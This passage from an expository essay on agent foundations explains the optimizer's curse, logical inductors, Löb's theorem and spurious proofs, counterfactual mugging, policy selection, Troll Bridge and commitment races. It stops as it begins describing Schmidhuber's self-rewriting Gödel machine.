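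The correction needs values for *m*, τ² and the error variances. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis can estimate the usual range of values from the options themselves. If a player's estimates for many moves have a variance of 1.5, and she knows that errors account for 1 of it, true differences account for the other 0.5. She should then keep only a third of each estimate's distance from the mean. With only three moves, the observed variance would be unreliable. The correction would also be wrong if she misjudged the size of her errors.

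The metalevel model of Hay and colleagues avoids the optimizer's curse by assumption, because its agent compares expected utilities that already take prior beliefs into account. Search rules that compare raw averages are still subject to the curse. It also affects the choice of computations. If an agent has noisy estimates of the value of computation (VOC) and always runs the computation with the highest estimate, that computation will usually be worth less than estimated, so the agent will tend to compute for too long.

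### Expecting to change one's mind

Suppose an agent picks one of the three worthless options because its estimate is +1, and keeps that estimate uncorrected. If it knows how such estimates arise, it can predict that further study of the option will lower the number. This is a sign that something is wrong with the estimate. If $\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}$ are the agent's expectations before and after more thought, then for any quantity *X* it should have

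$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}[X]\big]$$

The agent may still know which way its estimate will probably move. For example, someone might assign a 10% probability to a digit of pi being 7 before computing it with a flawless program. By her own estimate, that probability has a 90% chance of falling to zero and a 10% chance of rising to 100%. The unlikely 90-point rise balances the likely 10-point fall, so the average change is zero.

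Suppose instead that she gives the claim 10% today but expects to give it 30% on average tomorrow. Today she would sell for 10 cents a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and she would expect to buy it back tomorrow for 30 cents, losing 20 cents. If she has good reason to expect a higher estimate tomorrow, she already has good reason to raise her estimate today. The rule applies only if she regards the coming change as learning. Skyrms's condition M makes that requirement explicit, and it is stricter than the rule because it covers each possible later belief and not just their average.

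The chess player can use the rule to improve her first estimates. If her first estimate of a sacrifice falls by half a pawn on average when she studies the move, she should subtract half a pawn from her first estimate of the next sacrifice before she studies it.

She can also use it to judge how likely more thought is to reverse her choice. Suppose one move leads another by *v*, and *R* is the expected square of the total change in that lead if she could think without limit. Since she expects no change on average, *R* is the variance of the final lead. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then gives

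$$P(\text{reversal}) \leq \frac{R}{R + v^2}$$

With a lead of 0.6 pawns and a typical total change of 0.2 pawns, *R* is 0.04, and the chance of a reversal is at most 10%. Stockfish, a leading chess program, uses a cruder sign of instability and searches for longer if its preferred move has kept changing. The 10% bound is only as reliable as *R*, which the player forecasts herself. If she has overlooked a whole type of threat, she will set *R* too low and stop too soon.

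### When later beliefs deserve trust

For an agent that learns only by observation, the rule about averages follows from the laws of probability. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer must already believe it today. The laws don't guarantee this for an agent that changes its mind by thinking, because they assume that it has finished thinking.

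Garrabrant and colleagues prove an approximate version for logical inductors, whose probabilities no efficient trader can exploit without limit. Let $X_n$ be a quantity between 0 and 1 that mathematics determines, and let *f(n)* be some day after day *n*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X_n) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n)\big)$$

and the difference shrinks to zero as *n* grows. A trade shows the idea. Suppose the inductor prices $X_n$ at 10 cents today, and prices a promise to pay the later price of $X_n$ at 30 cents. A trader can buy $X_n$ and sell the promise, for a gain of 20 cents. On the later day the trader sells $X_n$ at whatever its price then is, and uses the money to keep the promise. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat this and win without limit.

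A further theorem concerns trust. Roughly, if φ is a claim and *p* is a probability,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

An inductor treats its own later confidence in a claim as good evidence for that claim. For example, it may currently give a claim a probability of 20%, but conditional on its later giving the claim more than 95%, its current probability is at least about 95%.

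The theorem holds under several conditions:

- It covers an endless sequence of claims, one for each day, that a fast program can write out. It guarantees nothing about any single claim.
- The later day must not be too hard to work out. The time needed to calculate *f(n)* may grow no faster than a fixed power of *f(n)* itself.
- The inductor's prices so far must determine the threshold *p* for each day, by a rule that is efficient to compute and varies continuously with those prices.
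- The condition "more than *p*" has a soft edge. Its weight rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability moves from *p* to slightly above *p*.
- The inequality is approximate. The error vanishes in the long run, but the theorem gives no date by which it will be small.

The soft edge handles claims about the inductor's own later prices, such as "on day *f(n)*, the probability of this claim will be below 50%". If the later probability is exactly 50%, the claim is false, so the inductor should give it almost no probability conditional on that. With a sharp edge, the theorem would require a conditional probability of about 50%. A soft edge lets the inductor trust its later beliefs in general and still improve on them for paradoxical claims.

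The theorem is about the mathematically defined output of the inductor's algorithm on day *f(n)*, not the computer that runs it. If someone tampers with the computer before then, there may be no reason to trust the number it displays.

### Löb's theorem

A proof looks like the safest output a computation can have. It doesn't depend on how many options the agent compared, and if the axioms are sound, more thought will not overturn it. Trouble can arise when the proof is about the agent itself, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it proves *P*. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

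$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Löb's theorem implies that a sound system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" only when it can also prove *P*. If arithmetic proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", for example, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A sound system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This leads to the Löbian obstacle, which limits how far an agent can trust a successor that reasons in the same system.

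The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*":

1. If *L* is provable, then so is "if *L* is provable, then *P*". The system can also prove that *L* is provable, so it can prove *P*. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *L* is provable, then *P* is provable".
2. By assumption, it also proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
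3. Together these give "if *L* is provable, then *P*". That is equivalent to *L*, so the system has proved *L*.
4. Since it has proved *L*, it can prove that *L* is provable. With step 3, this gives *P*.

A logical inductor can gain from experience some of the confidence in its axioms that a formal system can't get from proof. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor based on consistent axioms learns to assign nearly 100% probability to the claim that no proof below a given length derives a contradiction from them. That length can grow as fast as any computable function of the day. However, the inductor never becomes certain that no proof of any length derives a contradiction.

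### The five-and-ten problem

The agent described earlier kept taking $5 because it started with a false belief that taking $10 would leave it with nothing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that starts without that belief but proves the same thing.

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. It knows its own program and the program that describes the world. For a set time, it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

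It seems that the agent should take the 10, but if the search is long enough it always takes the 5. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the 5.
2. The world pays it 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
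3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
4. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's formal system can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

No step contains a logical mistake, and *P* is true because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10" directly from the program for the world. Both statements about the 10 are true because the agent never takes it. The proof licenses belief in *P*, but to choose, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took the 10.

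The spurious proof works partly because the agent's program takes the 5 whenever it finds such a proof and takes the 10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that searches proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one it finds about the payoffs of both bills. In this simple world, it finds the non-spurious proof first and takes the 10. But describing the world with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse makes the non-spurious proof longer. The spurious proof can then come first because it can skip most of that analysis.

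People can also make odd predictions about options they will not take. Someone who is about to pick up $10 and imagines taking the $5 instead may conclude that she would do so only if she were blind. This does no harm, because she takes the $10. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it never takes that option and never finds out that the prediction is wrong.

An agent that uses probabilities can have the same problem. If it is certain that it will take the 5, the probability of taking the 10 is zero, and its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the expected payoff defined but doesn't make it sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is nearly certain to turn left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to go badly because a damaged agent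 would do many other foolish things, so it may always turn left without learning anything about the road on the right.

### Forced exploration

A more promising repair is to make the agent take each option occasionally, whatever it believes. If it faces similar choices many times, it will eventually take the $10 and correct its estimate. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and not apply what it learns in them to other rounds.

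Exploration, like a BRIA's tests of its hypotheses, does little harm unless a mistake can be permanent. If an agent tries an option 1% of the time, and that option shuts it down for good, it will almost certainly be shut down within 1,000 rounds.

In the online discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant describes a way to reduce this danger. The agent uses a random number to decide whether to explore, makes exploration extremely rare, and learns by simulating the worlds in which the number came out differently. This works only if the real environment doesn't respond to what the agent does in the simulations. For example, a predictor that ran the same simulations could reward or punish the agent for its behaviour in them.

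Exploration can also give the wrong answer, because an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's program. If the applicant steals only as a rare random exploration, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may see no point in punishing it. The applicant then learns that stealing is profitable. But if it adopts stealing as its normal behaviour, the interviewer will see this and won't hire it.

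### Acting against any proof of one's own action

Another repair is the chicken rule. If the agent ever proves that it will take a particular action, it takes a different one. An agent with sound axioms never has to switch in this way. If it proved that it would take the 5, it would take the 10, and a sound system would have proved something false, which is impossible.

The rule blocks the argument from Löb's theorem at its first step. Suppose again that *P* is provable. The agent can then prove that taking the 10 would yield 0 and also, from the program for the world, that it would yield 10. Both can hold only if it doesn't take the 10, so it can prove that it will take the 5. Under the chicken rule, it then takes the 10 and gets $10, which makes *P* false. The provability of *P* therefore no longer makes *P* true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Garrabrant says in the same discussion that,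 given enough time, an agent with this rule will prove that the 5 yields 5 and the 10 yields 10.

The rule relies on the agent noticing every proof of its own action. Garrabrant points out that an agent with a haphazard search might prove "I take the 5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the 5" separately. The rule would then do nothing, and the spurious argument could succeed. This is a serious drawback for a bounded reasoner, which can't draw every consequence of what it has proved.

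Proofs about other agents can have the same effect. In another of Garrabrant's examples, two agents with the same program each choose between a 5 and a 10, and both get nothing if their choices differ. An agent that ignores only proofs about itself can still prove, through Löb's theorem, that its twin takes the 5. Taking the 10 then seems to yield nothing, so it takes the 5, and so does the twin. To avoid this, the agent has to recognise that a proof about the twin is also a proof about itself.

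The chicken rule can also backfire if the agent's axioms are inconsistent. Such an agent can prove anything, including that it will take the better option, so the rule would make it take a worse one. The agent can't rule out inconsistency by proof, and the Troll Bridge problem depends on that doubt.

A designer has an easier way to see that taking the 5 is a mistake. She can put different programs into the same problem and see that one that takes the 10 gets more. Bounded optimality judges agents this way. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that she has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, so that she can replace one agent with another. The agent is part of the world it reasons about and would have to find that division itself.

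## When further thinking makes the outcome worse

Good's theorem implies that a free computation can't lower the expected value of a choice if the computation affects the outcome only through that choice. This condition can fail when others predict how an agent will use a result and treat the agent accordingly. The agent can then end up worse off for having computed the result.

### Counterfactual mugging

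Suppose a perfectly reliable predictor looks up a remote digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 if the digit had been odd. The agent knows these rules. Vladimir Nesov describes this problem, with odd and even swapped, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. The original version of counterfactual mugging uses a coin toss instead of a digit.

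Before anyone computes the digit, the agent gives odd and even a probability of one half each. The policy of paying is then worth

$$\frac{1}{2}\times(-100) + \frac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Now suppose the agent first computes the digit for free and then does whatever looks best. If the digit is odd, paying only loses $100, so the agent refuses. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets nothing if the digit is even either. The free computation has reduced the agent's expected payoff from $4,950 to zero.

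Good's proof assumes that the agent can choose the best action for each result separately. In the mugging, the payoff for an even digit depends on what the agent would do if the digit were odd, so improving its response to one result can lower its payoff for the other.

*Counterfactual Mugging* includes a variant that makes the case for paying easier to accept. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way a coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays comes out $9,900 ahead whichever way the coin lands, while an agent that reasons only from the actual toss refuses and gets nothing. In the original problem, an agent that pays when the digit is odd certainly loses money, so paying may still seem absurd after the agent learns that the $10,000 was never available.

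A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the version with a digit is not well defined. If the digit is even, an agent that checks it will find it even, so it is unclear what the agent would have done after finding it odd. The predictor could run a copy of the agent and give it a false result. But the predictor would have to keep the copy from noticing, or the copy could pay in the simulation while the real agent refused.

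### Acting on an earlier choice

An agent is updateless about a fact if it acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning that fact. An agent that is updateless about the digit pays the $100.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a general argument for choosing policies instead of actions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. An agent that chooses among policies can always pick the one that responds to each observation in whatever way then looks best, so it gives up nothing. If it instead waits for the observation before picking an action, it can't always do what the best policy requires.

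In one example, a blackmailer can release a computer virus that would cost the agent at least $150 million. Once the virus is out, the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million. The virus would hurt the blackmailer too, so he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the release will pay, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so the blackmailer releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the blackmailer never releases it and the agent loses nothing.

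Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in the discussion of Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), that an updateless agent can learn anything safely because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. It can compute the digit, see that it is odd, and pay anyway. The computation does harm only if its result changes how the agent responds to the mugging.

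If the outcome depends on a coin toss, the agent can ask which policy looked best before the toss. But the digit of pi was never undetermined. It had a probability of one half only because the agent hadn't yet thought about it, so the agent has to decide how much of its thinking to disregard. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that consistency seems to require a fixed set of starting probabilities for mathematical claims. A bounded reasoner would then have to rely on these, even though they are the worst probabilities it will have, and it would keep paying even if the digit became as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

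### A short computation that picks a rule for a longer one

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes a compromise in which the agent thinks briefly and then chooses a rule for how the results of its later thinking will determine its action. Demski calls this policy selection too, but his rules respond to the results of computation as well as to observations.

The agent faces problem number *n* and has time to run a logical inductor for *n* steps. Let $P_n$ be the inductor's probabilities at that point. Let *f* be a function that grows much more slowly than *n*, such as the logarithm. The procedure has three steps:

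1. Run the inductor for only $m = f(n)$ steps.
2. Use its expectations at that point to choose a rule from a list $\mathcal{P}_n$. Each rule is a program that takes $P_n$ as its input and returns an action.
3. Run the inductor for all *n* steps, give $P_n$ to the chosen rule, and take the action that it returns.

The early stage chooses the rule with the highest expected utility:

$$\text{best}_n = \operatorname*{argmax}_{p \in \mathcal{P}_n} \; \mathbb{E}_m\big[U(x) \mid f(x) = m,\ \text{policy}(x) = p\big]$$

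The formula refers to an unspecified problem *x* because the early stage may be too short for the agent to have considered any claims about *n* itself. It scores a rule by how well the rule does on problems with the same early stage. If *f* is the logarithm to base 2, rounded down, an agent with a million steps chooses its rule after 19 steps, and so does every agent with 524,288 to 1,048,575 steps. The rule can still take the exact problem into account once the longer run is complete.

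In rare rounds, which the early stage can't predict, the agent explores by picking a rule at random. The list of rules also has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, most rules would have poor estimates, and the rule with the highest estimate would usually be worse than estimated, as the optimizer's curse implies. With slow growth, a trader inside the inductor has time to find all the rules with estimates near the highest and bet that they are overpriced, which removes any systematic error.

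In the mugging, the early stage can't compute the digit, so it gives odd and even equal probabilities and chooses a rule that requires paying. The longer run may establish that the digit is odd, but the agent still pays because it follows the rule. According to Demski, the agent learns to pay whenever the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Extra computing power can hurt an agent even when it faces a predictor weaker than itself. In Newcomb's problem, there is a closed box and an open box containing $1,000, and the agent can take either the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

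In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has time for *n* steps of computation and the predictor has time for only *g(n)*, which is fewer. The agent can therefore repeat the predictor's calculation and find out what is in the closed box. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation, but it learns from earlier problems that the agent always takes both, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

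Policy selection works here if *f(n)* is small enough compared with *g(n)*. Suppose the agent has a million steps and chooses its rule in the first 19, while the predictor has 1,000. The agent can't work out in 19 steps what the predictor will do, but the predictor can repeat those steps and see which rule they lead to. As far as the agent can tell at that point, the contents of the closed box depend on the rule, so it chooses to take only that box. The agent later learns exactly what is in the box and still leaves the $1,000 behind.

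The best rule depends on how the predictor decides what to put in the closed box. If it fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box, the best rule is to take both boxes almost 5% of the time, which adds nearly $50 on average. If it instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each percentage point added to the chance of taking both boxes loses $10,000 and gains $10 on average, so the best rule is always to take only the closed box.

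### XOR blackmail

A predictor can also exploit an agent by sending it news that depends on how the agent would respond. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading program that faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the program would pay him $100 million if he asked by letter. He sends the letter if either there is a scandal or the program would pay, but not both. The letter explains this procedure. The problem has the same structure as XOR blackmail, which is named after the "exclusive or" in the condition.

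Paying doesn't prevent scandals, and a comparison of policies favors refusing. But once the letter arrives, the program can reason that paying is better, because it loses $100 million and there is no scandal if it pays, but loses $150 million in a scandal if it refuses.

| Policy | When the letter arrives | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Only if there is a scandal (0.4%) | $0.6 million |
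| Pay | Only if there is no scandal (99.6%) | $100.2 million |

In Demski's version, the predictor tests how a simulated copy of the agent responds to the letter, whether or not it sends the real agent a letter. The early stage of policy selection chooses a rule before any letter arrives. It gives the disaster the same probability under either rule, so it learns to choose the rule that refuses.

### Troll Bridge

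Policy selection fails on a problem in which a troll guards a bridge. An agent that does not cross gets 5. If it crosses because its chosen rule recommends crossing, it gets 10. If it crosses because it is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

The agent would do well to cross whenever it isn't exploring. Demski, who credits the ideas mainly to Sam Eisenstat, argues that it will eventually refuse. Let *C* be the claim "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

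1. Suppose the early stage has found a proof of *C* by step *f(n)*.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then either its chosen rule recommends crossing, or it is exploring.
3. If *n* is large enough, the early stage's expectations agree with what it has proved. It expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so it has chosen a rule that stays.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
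5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if the agent crosses, it gets 0. This is *C*, and it follows from the assumption in step 1.
6. So if *C* has a proof that the early stage can find in time, *C* is true. The agent's formal system can follow this reasoning, so it proves this too.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *C*.
8. Once the early stage has found this proof, it chooses to stay, and the agent crosses only when it explores.

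In the five-and-ten problem, exploration shows the agent that taking the $10 pays $10, but on the bridge it reinforces the agent's mistaken belief that crossing is bad, because the troll punishes every exploratory crossing. If the agent explores in 1% of rounds and crosses in half of those, it averages about 5 a round. If its usual rule were to cross, it would average about 9.9.

*Troll Bridge*, a longer account of the problem, describes an agent that uses the chicken rule instead of exploration. The agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing would set off the explosion, so it stays put however small the loss would be. If a safe crossing is worth 10 and an explosion loses only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk would cross even if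 it thought the chance of a safe crossing was only one in a million.

One could defend the agent's reasoning, since crossing would indeed be a sign that something had gone wrong with the agent. *Troll Bridge* answers this defense with an example from chess. To work out what would follow from a move, a player has to set aside the thought that only a fool would play it. Otherwise she might reject a good move that looks foolish only because she rejects it.

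An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can cross the bridge if it initially expects crossing to go well. A logical inductor can cross safely for a long time, but then find the proof and stop crossing, so further thinking leaves it worse off even though the troll's behaviour has not changed.

The proof is less secure for logical inductors than for agents that reason by proof alone. Demski hadn't checked his sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano gave the example of an inductor in which a trader that favors crossing starts with 90% of the wealth. Demski replied that if the inductor's prices jump to 100% as soon as it has a proof, this trader immediately loses its influence. He conceded that the argument might fail if the prices approach 100% quickly but don't jump there.

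If the argument does work, a slower-growing *f* can only delay the failure, though perhaps for a very long time, because the early stage eventually finds the proof. If the proof takes 10,000 steps to find and *f* is the logarithm to base 2, the agent won't find it until *n* has more than 3,000 digits. But even with a trillion steps in total, such an agent chooses its rule after 39 steps, which may be too few to choose sensibly about anything else.

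### When to choose the rule

An agent that chooses its rule too late already knows the harmful fact. In the mugging, paying is the better policy as long as the digit has more than about a 1% chance of being even, since 1% of $10,000 about equals 99% of $100. The early stage therefore has to end before the agent is 99% sure that the digit is odd.

If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are chaotic. Suppose someone asks it for $100, saying he would have given it $10,000 if 2 + 2 were 5. An agent that chose its policy so early that it still gave 2 + 2 = 5 a probability of 2% would pay. Demski accepts that an agent must entertain stranger possibilities to pay when the digit is easier to compute. He calls policy selection a "dirty hack" because the theory doesn't specify how fast *f* should grow.

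For some facts, there may be no stage early enough for the agent to decide without knowing them. Demski imagines a creator who examined an agent's code and ran it only because it would plant flowers. The agent would prefer not to plant flowers, but would rather plant them than not exist. If it decides at an early stage, before it knows whether it exists, it will choose to plant them. But if the designer has included the agent's existence among its axioms, the agent knows that it exists even at the earliest stage, and it may see no reason to plant anything.

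Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and decide then how to handle each one. Demski answered that an inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise them.

Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. The agent would run the inductor for *f(f(n))* steps, use the result to decide how to choose a rule at stage *f(n)*, and then apply that rule to $P_n$. With a million steps in total, the agent would use the first four to decide how to use the next 15. Demski thought it better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. An agent that is updateless about too much could hand control to beings that we believe don't exist, while being updateless about too little could make it miss chances to cooperate.

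Soto objected more generally that each extra level in Ngo's proposal gives some protection against acting on a harmful fact but also gives more influence to a stage that knows less. The agent has to find a point between learning too little, which leaves its beliefs chaotic, and learning too much, which exposes it to harmful facts. To find that point, it would have to know in advance which information it wants to act on. It could know this only by having already thought at length or by having lucky starting beliefs. This is the regress problem again, and here the choice of *f* is what goes unchecked.

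Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, became more doubtful about the whole approach. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a family of proposals for building updateless agents.) For a short early stage to work well, the agent's beliefs at that stage would at least have to reflect how unreliable they are, so that the agent could choose to wait when that was best. Ideally, they would allow for everything that later thinking might reveal. Logical induction doesn't meet this standard, and Demski knew of no theory that did.

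### Races to commit

Demski also worries about what happens when two updateless agents meet. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, both get 0, and if neither does, both lose 10. A driver who throws out her steering wheel can't swerve, so an opponent who sees this and wants to avoid a crash has to swerve.

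In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit as soon as possible. The timing that matters is when each agent learns about the other, not clock time. An agent that works out that its opponent has committed will give in, so it would have done better to commit before working this out. Each agent gains by committing early, but together they would do better to learn more first.

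The danger is that both drivers commit before either knows what the other has done. Suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will commit in ignorance. If she commits, her expected payoff is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. Suppose also that if she waits and the other driver doesn't commit, both swerve. Waiting is then worth −0.05, so she commits. The other driver reasons in the same way, and they crash.

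Even agents that want only fair treatment can end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different definitions of fairness. For example, suppose two agents must share a store of fuel. Agent A's payoff is the fraction of the store it gets. Agent B needs only half the store to reach its maximum payoff of 1, and smaller amounts give it proportionally less.

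The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two payoffs, which gives each agent half the fuel. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same proportion of the most they could hope for, so A gets two thirds of the fuel. If A has committed to accepting no less than two thirds and B no less than half, no division satisfies both. They may fight over the fuel even though each demand is reasonable.

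Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents wouldn't necessarily foresee this, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they have had time to recognize it. People seldom make such commitments, but they can't rewrite themselves to carry out a threat, as a program could. He isn't certain that the problem is serious in practice.

Demski describes two updateless agents in this position as racing "to make the most uninformed decision". A whole policy is harder to choose than a single action, yet each agent tries to choose one with less time and less knowledge. A single agent can choose well without using what it has observed because its earlier and later selves start from the same beliefs. But two agents that disregard what they have learned about each other have no reason to expect their starting beliefs to match.

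In 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent commit before it simulates the other agent, so that what the other would do can't influence its commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that this solution can keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster. In the fuel example, the two demands exceed the supply by one sixth, and the agents would lose far less by dealing with that excess than by fighting over the whole store.

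The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, is studying a related idea called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. The two agents might agree to settle clashing demands by lot instead of fighting, with the same chances of winning as in a fight. This helps only if the milder conflict doesn't encourage either agent to demand more. The group's 2026 agenda, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda*, includes work on what could lock agents out of such arrangements. An early commitment to fight could do this.

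### Giving up one advantage for another

In the 2024 post on updatelessness, Soto argues that an agent can't avoid all these losses by choosing a better policy. For each piece of information, the agent has to decide whether to let its action depend on it. If it does, it can respond well to what others have done, but they may exploit its responsiveness. If it doesn't, nobody can manipulate it this way, but it may stick to a policy that leads to a crash.

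In Chicken, with the payoffs used here, a driver should commit if she thinks the other driver has less than a 10% chance of committing, and wait if she thinks the chance is higher. No rule gives the right choice for every starting belief, and she has to estimate this chance before she learns about the other driver, because she might regret letting her choice depend on what she learns. Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent can learn anything without harm, but the agent must still decide how to use what it learns, which is difficult.

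Soto and Yudkowsky disagree about whether much more intelligent agents would solve the problem. Soto grants that great intelligence makes many hard tasks easy, such as beating a human at Go, but beating a copy of oneself doesn't get easier, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents may find better ways to coordinate and also better ways to take a little more than their share. Soto doesn't show that the second effect is larger, so his argument leaves the outcome open.

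A commenter on the post proposes an agent that is updateless about observations but acts on the results of all its computations. This agent pays in a counterfactual mugging decided by a coin flip but refuses to pay in one decided by a digit of pi. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which would remove much of the pressure behind commitment races. The commenter accepts the loss in the digit version because such cases seem rare. The agent would also presumably take both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor, since it learns by computation what is in the closed box.

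Soto replies that there may be no sharp line between computation and observation, and that other agents may still gain by being updateless about logic, which would leave an agent that followed the proposal open to exploitation. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) takes a similar view of how much updatelessness can achieve. It argues that choosing policies makes good use of existing coordination, for example between one agent's actions at different times, but doesn't create coordination between agents that have never considered each other.

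### Learning instead of committing

Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed Turing reinforcement learning, would instead start from repeated experience, because she thinks a decision problem without any history of learning may be a poor starting point or may not make sense at all. To study agents that can read each other's code, she would repeatedly pair up learners from a population to play games and show each player the other's program. She sees little reason to have the agents prove theorems about each other.

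Repetition can partly replace policy selection. Over 100 muggings with different digits, half of them even, an agent that always pays ends up with $495,000 and one that always refuses ends up with nothing. An agent that compares whole policies by their total reward can therefore learn to pay without choosing an *f*, but one that judged each payment only by its reward in the same round would learn to refuse, because every payment loses $100. Kosoy's regret bounds compare whole policies, so they favour the agent that pays.

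She also describes a way to get some benefits of repetition in a single game. Each player submits a program that must always have an answer ready. The programs have access to each other and run until a random moment, when their current answers become final. One program starts with "cooperate", simulates its opponent and then copies the opponent's answer.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 1, and each player gets 0.3 if both defect. If the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step and the copying program needs ten steps to react, a program that always defects gets about 0.37 on average against it, compared with 0.7 for cooperating.

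Demski objects to relying on repetition because an agent shouldn't have to meet each kind of problem many times first. Once a player understands the rules of chess, she should be able to find good moves by thinking, without playing a long series of real games. An agent that faces only one mugging in its life can't learn from repeated muggings.

By 2019, however, Demski had moved closer to Kosoy's position. He still thought agents should be updateless about observations, but he doubted that this made sense for logical facts. He suggested that an agent might learn when to be updateless instead of starting out that way. He also thought agents need experience, real or imagined, to predict each other well enough to cooperate. But the folk theorem applies to repeated play too, so agents that learn this way can still settle into mutual defection.

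## Changing one's own code on the strength of a proof

If a program can rewrite its own code, a single rewrite can change everything it does from then on, including its metalevel choices about which computations to run, when to stop, and how to decide whether to rewrite itself again. If the rewrite is a mistake, the new code may also be worse at noticing mistakes.

The strictest safeguard is to make a change only after proving it is an improvement. Suppose a chess program could replace its search routine with one that skips more lines of play. Even if the new routine has won most of its test games, the program keeps the old one until it has a proof that switching is better.

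### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes its own code on the strength of a proof. Hutter's algorithm also searches for proofs about programs, but its proof search never changes. A Gödel machine can replace any of its software, including its proof search.

The initial program, *p*, has two parts. The problem solver acts in the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher works from axioms that the designers wrote into *p*. These axioms describe how the hardware responds to each instruction, what the memory contains at the start (including *p* itself), what the designers know about the environment, and which events count as reward. They also include the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability.

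The axioms define the machine's utility too, for example as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{time}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

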